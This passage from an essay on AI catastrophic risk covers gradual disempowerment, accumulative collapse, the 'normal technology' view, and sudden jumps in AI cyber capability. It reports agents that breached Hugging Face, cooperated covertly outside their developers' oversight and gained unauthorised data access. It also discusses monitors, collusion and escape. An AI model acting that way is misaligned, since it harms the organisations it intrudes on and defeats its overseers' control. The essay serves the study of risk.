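where *q* is quality, *c* is cost, *m* is how well the rest of the organisation fits that choice, and *η* sets how much the fit counts. The fit improves with use, as colleagues adapt their own work to the system. Suppose an office's clerks score 4 for quality over cost, and fit adds 3 points to whoever does the work now. An AI system has to score more than 7 to replace the clerks. If its supplier later raises the price until it scores only 3, the clerks would be better value, but the office keeps the AI because 3 plus 3 is more than 4. The system would have to fall below 1 before the office took the clerks back. Shu and Wei have no data to show how large the effect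 is in practice, and an office could weaken it by keeping some clerks in training.

### A state that no longer needs wages

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from workers' wages and spending, 10% from AI companies and 20% from elsewhere. A general strike that stopped all the revenue from workers for a month would cost it about 6% of its annual revenue, while it would lose less than 1% if the AI companies refused to pay for a month.

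In one scenario, companies replace most of their staff with AI over 20 years, and the government taxes their profits to pay every citizen an allowance. Taxes on wages then provide 15% of government revenue, and taxes on AI companies provide 65%. A month's strike by workers would cost the government about 1% of a year's revenue, while a month's refusal to pay by the companies would cost more than 5%. Citizens may be richer than before and can still vote, and no minister has decided that they should matter less. But when ministers write the budget, a new school no longer brings in much future tax, while a power station for a data centre does.

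People who live on the allowance also depend on the state to keep paying it, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. If the government also uses AI agents to collect taxes and run the police, it needs fewer officials who might refuse an order. A party that wants to reverse these changes would have to confront the companies that fund the budget, while relying on civil servants who no longer know how to work without those companies.

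It could still win an election, though, and ministers who can lose their jobs have a reason to care about voters whether or not the voters pay tax. So for the example to work, voting must also stop working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI could cause this by giving states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to act together. Oil states are a partial test of the rest of the example. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. That suggests revenue matters less where strong institutions came first. It doesn't settle the question for AI, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

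### Decisive and accumulative risk

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could end quietly, with people comfortable and powerless, whereas the slow process in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) ends in a crash. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, typically the act of a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. People usually discuss these smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social problems, and Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to study them separately from existential risk.

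Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust their governments or the news, attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

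The accumulative account therefore includes a sudden collapse, but most of the cause builds up before the trigger. For example, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and this capacity shrinks by 4% a year. A shock of size 50 arrives every ten years. In year 10 the capacity is about 66, and the society recovers. In year 20 it is about 44, and an identical shock destroys the society. The capacity had already fallen below 50 in year 17, but no shock occurred that year, so investigators would naturally blame the one in year 20. If repairs take five years to work, the point of no return is year 15, because people would have to start repairs by then to survive the second shock. That is two years before a shock of that size could destroy the society.

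Kasirzadeh writes that once a society is fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could start the collapse. Her example is simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents, which doesn't show this because such attacks would be a disaster even for a healthy society. She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks can spread fast, but most of those economies recovered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that researchers have argued that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Her arguments for the accumulative hypothesis support the possibility of a global catastrophe better than that of a permanent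 one.

### Could people correct the drift?

A gradual loss of control gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that they treat the public as passive onlookers. People have fought technologies that threatened their living before, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Today's opponents include skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that control would be lost in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. He expects backlash and conflict, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of superhuman AI,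 and thinks they could change the technology's direction before superhuman AI arrives.

This objection is a good reason to doubt that control would be lost smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would be lost. Jedlička concedes that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that a society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest. Loom-breakers and strikers also had some power because employers and governments needed people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states with AI-run security forces could contain a revolt. If they are right, resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

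British history gives some support to each side. The tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has no say in how the government spends it, which shows that formal control can outlast real control by centuries. But kings knew when they were losing power. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II fled after his opponents invited in a replacement. People who were losing power to AI might also fight to keep it, and the loss would then include battles that could be dated.

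Law and competition might also protect people without a revolt. Shareholders own companies and voters choose governments, so both could insist that AI serve them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers had solved alignment. It guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Someone who accepted the guess and gave those other outcomes a 20% chance would give this one 2%, which is still a lot for a permanent loss. Legal ownership also depends on the state to enforce it, so people who live on their investments need a state that still answers to them.

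Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that is loyal to them and argues for their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that this would help somewhat. But companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human, and she can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to a company's best one. Even if every AI were equally capable, a company's AIs could share information and work towards a single aim, while a million citizens' AIs would represent people who want different things. He concludes that people would also need a state designed to preserve their power. His prediction about the cheap AI is uncertain. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences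 in intelligence affect bargaining, and says his group had to cut its experiments on the question to almost nothing for lack of money.

A slow process should also offer many chances to intervene, which is the strongest reason for hope. The response window, *W*, may be decades long. But people can also take a very long time to notice the danger and agree on it when no single change looks alarming. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not say which warning signs they should look for or what levels would be dangerous.

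*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides early evidence about individuals. It studies real chatbot use, looking for cases in which an AI leaves its user less able to act on their own values. It doesn't count deference to an AI as harmful in itself. It connects these cases to a wider loss of control by arguing that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it. Evidence about individuals can't show whether this is happening to companies or governments.

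### Slow commitments

If this view is right, a list of points of no return should include slow commitments as well as dramatic decisions. A government could pass its point of no return when its last experienced tax inspectors retire, even if no model has escaped and no one has called an emergency meeting. Such commitments often involve a decision that looks routine. Jedlička gives the Gauge Act of 1846, which set the width of Britain's railway tracks, as an example of how such choices last.

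| Slow commitment | A step that could look routine | What would keep it reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence in government | Closing the last office that can pay benefits without AI | Trained staff who regularly do the work by hand |
| Dependence in defence | Retiring human crews because AI reacts faster | Crews and command procedures that still work without AI |
| Dependence on AI revenue | Replacing most wage taxes with taxes on a few companies | Several sources of revenue, and reserves to survive losing one |
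| Growing permissions for agents | Letting agents approve their own access to new systems | Approval by people outside the project |

The last row follows Shu and Wei, who would bar AI systems from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or energy, or expanding their own powers without outside approval. They point out that even with a low error rate, a system that acts often enough can be likely to cause an irreversible loss. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, and the actions are independent, a million actions have about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

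A list that included every purchase of AI software would be useless. It could include dependence on AI only where returning to manual control would take too long, as it did for the electricity company in the first section, which needed 21 days. A defence ministry could estimate how long it would take to resume each essential job without AI, test the estimate in an exercise, and compare it with how long the country could manage if that job went undone.

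## The view that failures will remain recoverable

Other researchers expect people to be able to correct their mistakes with AI for decades to come. They accept that things will go wrong, but they expect a company's bad decision to lead to accidents, lawsuits and repairs, as bad decisions about cars and aircraft have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out an influential version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They offer the essay as a worldview rather than a proof, and it does not cover military AI.

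A decision made next year could be final only if a new model quickly gained power over things that matter, the safeguards around it failed, and nobody could repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

### From capability to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption. Methods can improve suddenly, but separate constraints limit how fast products can be developed and adopted. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

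Adoption is slower still where mistakes hurt people. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand good results on minor tasks before they trust any system with major ones, and to shut down a system that misbehaves along the way. If harm can grow only as fast as use, people would have a long time to respond. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the big effects, good and bad, to come over decades, "not months or years".

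Attackers can use AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). AI companies hardly have to wait either, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan allows for this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says he thinks the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, though he and Kapoor have also published case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

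### Forecasts that allow more time

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

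An expert who gave both median answers would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the forecast is more cautious than "AGI in 2050" suggests. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a single year nearly as high, if development does not slow.

Much of this gap may come from the definition, because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years. An AI system could be better than any person at breaking into computers but worse than a good lawyer at handling a divorce, and it would be dangerous well before it met the panel's standard. The year 2050 is therefore a poor guide to how long people have to prepare. The panel also answered before the July attack on Hugging Face. The Institute itself found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median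 expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. This argument reasonably supports a late date for AGI as the panel defined it, but it is less convincing for hacking, where passing a realistic test can be much the same as hacking a real system.

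### Safeguards outside the model

People who fear superintelligence generally expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power. They think the debate concentrates too much on two extremes, trusting a model to judge what is safe and having a person approve everything it does. An operator has options between these, such as auditing a system before using it, monitoring it while it works, and limiting its access to what the task requires. Engineers can make an agent's actions reversible, or add a circuit breaker that stops the agent automatically when some measure passes a limit. Stock markets adopted such breakers after automated trading apparently contributed to a crash in 2010.

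Several imperfect safeguards can be very strong together, but only if they fail separately. Suppose three safeguards each stop 80% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 0.8% of harmful actions get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same actions, 20% get through. If an engineer switches all three off to run a test, everything gets through. An agent that wanted to escape would also look for actions that none of the safeguards could stop. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough.

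Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to trust AI monitors for now in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. If so, a second model monitoring the first shares no hidden aim with it and has no reason to help it deceive people. Developers can then make detection more likely by adding monitors, which would be useless if all the monitors colluded with the model they were watching. Barak admits that he has not proved this and that more capable models might begin to scheme. He wants developers to look for scheming throughout training, so they can catch it before a model becomes good at it.

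The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit his description, because they were after information about their own test. But they also worked together through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. This shows that agents can cooperate against the rules without sharing any grand aim, though these agents had similar tasks, so it doesn't show that a monitor with a different task would have joined in.

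### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. In a 2026 essay, they use the internet as an example. When worms spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage, defenders improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people who reported flaws, but nobody restricted access to computers. Defenders against AI-assisted biological attacks could similarly screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses.

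The main alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it brittle because it depends on a single barrier. They argue that competitors can match the best models within months, and that one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat the policy. If restrictions delay competitors by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, which are now poorly defended.

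The plan has two weaknesses, which Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge. First, resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to fund it, and the two think the US government is bad at this. A president can restrict a company with one order, which makes restriction tempting even where it works less well. Second, they cautiously recommend some measures that would make a superintelligence harder to control, including the release of open models. They want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government could then stop only new releases, because it could not recall weights already published.

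### Whether prevention could be irreversible

If drastic prevention required someone to take lasting control of AI, that control could itself be a point of no return. Kapoor and Narayanan warn of a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and research. They expect that a government that started by restricting the most capable models would later have to restrict open models, and then whatever powerful digital technology came next.

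Barak explains how AI could help a government keep such powers. Officials who are told to pursue the government's opponents can leak the order, complain publicly or resign, but AI systems doing the same work would do none of these. Legislatures and courts have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check a government that acts at the speed of AI. A few people with sole access to the best models could gain a large advantage over everyone else. Barak therefore worries about measures that reduce competition among AI companies or reserve advanced models for a few people.

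In one scenario he sketches, terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic harm. The US government panics and, to prevent a disaster, bars new models from general use, so that only the AI companies and national security agencies have them. Rumours spread about what the secret systems can do. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. The ban helps to cause a war when one country eventually believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

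Barak thinks governments should keep a verified pause among their options, and he does not say that prevention is irreversible. But he has practical doubts about a pause. Companies forbidden to train new models might compete even harder to win customers with their existing ones. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from capability work, and very intrusive inspection could itself concentrate power. A pause could also protect the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the standing of countries that had already tested a bomb. Still, he was pleasantly surprised by the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 Plan A, which combines a pause with full research transparency and wide access to AI.

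Governments sometimes give up restrictive powers. The United States once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed that the state should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually ended these restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves report. This was possible because judges, companies and protesters remained independent of the officials who wanted the powers. They would also remain independent under a pause that expires unless a legislature renews it, but they might not under a secret state programme with sole control of the best models.

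The US administration fears a different permanent loss. It holds that slowing down would give China the lead in AI, and President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Barak shares part of this concern. He thinks a world dominated by China would not be free unless China's government changed, and he wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead by building more computing power and electricity supply.

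The administration's argument fits poorly with the idea that AI is a normal technology. If competitors can match the best models within months, the United States could also catch up after losing its lead, so the loss would be recoverable. The lead is worth almost any risk only if whoever holds it at some critical moment can keep it permanently. That would require a sudden jump in capability, perhaps from AI that improves itself, which would also leave people little time to correct a mistake in their own systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, treats resilience and risk management as part of the competition because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent condition for every country.

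### The incidents of 2026 as a test

The damage from the July attack was limited and people repaired it. Greyling's *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Hugging Face detected the intruders, contained them and rebuilt the affected machines. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to concern the test they were taking, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the attack did not affect OpenAI's own customer data.

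The defence also gave some support to the case against nonproliferation. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use the best American ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The US administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Those limits hampered a defender and did nothing to stop the attack, which came from a model that OpenAI was testing internally without its usual safeguards.

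Containment did much worse than repair. The AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation* describes how it failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without anyone noticing. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). A news headline listed in Search Engine's *The machines are learning… to do crimes?* (2026) cites sources saying that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data.

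According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them during these tests. Using this existing safeguard could have shortened the detection time, *d*, by about a week. The delay did little harm because the agents' goals were so limited. If a group of agents had used the same week to copy itself to computers around the world, people might not have been able to recover.

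The incidents also showed a gap in the 2025 essay's account of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to test a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones. In July the danger arose during the test itself, although nobody had trusted the agents with anything important.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede much of this. They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also made too little of how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in a single field such as hacking. In 2025 they had predicted that market forces would be the main means of keeping AI under control, because badly controlled systems make poor products. They now want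 laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They also say that controlling more capable agents will require investment in better methods than those that exist now.

They still hold the claim that matters most for recovery, that dangerous behaviour appears in small failures before it can cause large ones. They call this the continuity hypothesis. They think the summer's events support it, because the public learned about the rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small.

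But the agents were bad at covering their tracks, and their developers still didn't notice what they were doing. Small failures can warn people only if someone is looking for them, and the record omits any that nobody has found. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that known control methods would have prevented the July attack. If so, the companies' main fault was neglect, which managers can correct much sooner than researchers can solve alignment. The reply is convincing about July, but it also means that recovery depends on whether companies change their habits before their agents get better at hiding.

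Expecting failures to be recoverable does not settle whether to slow down. Gary Marcus is sceptical of the extinction warnings, but in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he calls for a slowdown or a pause, because nobody can guarantee that incidents like the hack won't happen again or predict how serious they might become. He doubts that the industry will slow down unless companies are clearly liable for the harm they cause.

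## Why danger can arrive suddenly while capability grows steadily

Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis helps people only if small failures grow into large ones slowly enough for someone to act, which would not happen in a step change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but the same smooth trend in capability could lead to either. Steady growth can cause sudden harm when it crosses a threshold, as when a river rising two centimetres every hour floods a town once it tops the bank.

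There are four main reasons to expect something similar from AI. Long tasks fail unless every step succeeds, tests can miss a change until it is large, a company that has trained a model can immediately run a great many copies of it, and a system with hidden aims might wait for a chance to act on them.

### Long tasks need every step to succeed

To take over a company's network, an intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords, move between machines and so on. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, the intruder completes *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), the number of steps the intruder can complete half the time.

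| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | about 14 |
| 0.98 | 52% | about 34 |
| 0.99 | 72% | about 69 |

A test of single steps would show little difference between 98% and 99%, but the intruder with the 99% rate can manage tasks twice as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that progress can appear to slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete still grows exponentially.

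The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

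If the steps were independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 3 times in 10 and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10, so a gain of two percentage points per step would double the success rate. But ten attempts are very few. If two models were equally good, the second would still finish at least three more attempts than the first about one time in eight. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, and this is better evidence that it had improved. AISI pointed out that the gain came without a new model release, so a regulator that tested models only at release would have missed it.

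The simulation was easier than a real attack because AISI gave the models access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, but they don't show how it would perform against good defences.

#### Why real steps are not independent

The results suggest that some steps are much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished 30%. The samples are too small to prove anything, but this pattern is what we would expect if models get stuck at a few hard steps. In that case, success could rise even more abruptly than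 the table suggests, because a model that learns the one missing skill can also complete every step after it.

A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on each new step fell as the task went on. Within 15 turns, even the best model answering without written reasoning had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own at turn 100. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. This change of method also produced a large jump in how many steps a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could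 not manage four without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100.

But an agent that notices its mistakes can repair them, and then *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is too pessimistic. Researchers have used METR's data on how often models complete tasks of different lengths to try to find out which effect is stronger. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted the data reasonably well, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

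Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data Ord used cannot show that a model's failure rate falls as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. A model will succeed on about 63% of ten-minute tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that would imply 6% success on hour-long tasks, but with this mix the model succeeds on 27%, nearly all of them the easier kind. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate may rise, although that result rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

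Repeated runs also show how much a model's success depends on the task rather than on luck. If runs were independent and had the success rates predicted by the usual curve, all of a model's attempts at a given task should have the same result about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they do so 83% of the time. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten by luck can reach a 90% chance of at least one success by trying 22 times. But if the model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the other nine, retrying a network after a failure doesn't help, and the attacker has to find a different victim.

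Even with perfect independence, the rise would take months. METR's data imply that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At Ord's constant failure rate, a model that completes 5-hour tasks half the time has a 6% chance of completing a 20-hour task. A year and three doublings later, its successor has a 71% chance. The measured curve is flatter than this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than the ones they complete half the time, so moving from 50% to 80% on a given task would take eight to ten months at the same pace. A security team can do a good deal in that time, but the rise would be effectively sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

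### How tests create and hide jumps

The first big argument about sudden abilities was partly about how tests were scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their performance improved sharply.

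In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time. It will get the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, that rises to 41%, and at 95%, to 81%. Marking only whole answers therefore makes steady improvement on each digit look like an ability appearing from almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a smoothly rising score looks like a sudden jump when a test reports only whether the score has passed a fixed mark.

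Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this, but noted that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to grade. Later work partly supported them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability a model gave to the correct choice, which can change gradually, and still found a tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once. By late 2026 the dispute had largely ended without a clear winner, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the jumps but not all.

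Who was right matters less for catastrophic risk, because real harm often depends on crossing a threshold. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. Danger can therefore jump even if ability rises smoothly. Schaeffer's argument does imply a chance of warning, since people who measure the smoothly rising ability can see the jump coming. AISI does this by counting completed steps as well as completed attacks. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps before any model had finished the attack, which was a sign that one might soon finish it.

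Three well-known measures of AI progress give rather different impressions of 2026. METR's chart of time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows steady exponential growth up to Claude Mythos Preview in May. The chart stops there because METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. The best score was 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024.

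Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose sharply in 2026. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at the launch in March, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) the Foundation reports 62.7% for OpenAI's new model in September. GPT-6 Astra was far beyond any earlier model on this test but roughly on trend by Epoch's index. If an index simply averaged 40 tests (Epoch's method is more complicated), a 62-point rise on one of them would raise the index by only about 1.6 points. A broad index can therefore stay on trend while a single ability goes from nearly absent to good, and the danger depends on which ability that is.

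GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test on the same day, using a different harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it can see and remember. The lower score came from the Foundation's standard harness, which the Foundation treats as the fair comparison between models. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months was therefore only partly due to progress in models. The 37-point gap between the two September scores still matters, because anyone who uses the model can improve the software around it. A company might judge a model safe after testing it with a plain harness, then find a month later that somebody has written a better harness.

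Limiting how much text a model can read and write during a test can hide its ability in the same way. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task in its main set of cybersecurity tests. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. When a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much better it is than its predecessor.

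Even a chart that has not reached its limit may have an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. Among longer tasks, difficulty could level off again, making a modest improvement in a model look like a very large leap, or rise steeply, making real progress look like stagnation.

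### A finished model can run in many copies at once

An AI company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers will hold, whereas a country that wants 100,000 more surgeons has to train every one of them. The number of copies is large because training a model takes so much more computing than running one copy.

By a standard approximation, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* arithmetical operations. For each token the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Once training is over it only has to predict, so each token it generates costs about 2*N* operations. The computing that went into training would therefore generate

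6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Whatever the size of the model, the same computers could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than a person, that is enough for roughly 116,000 copies running continuously.

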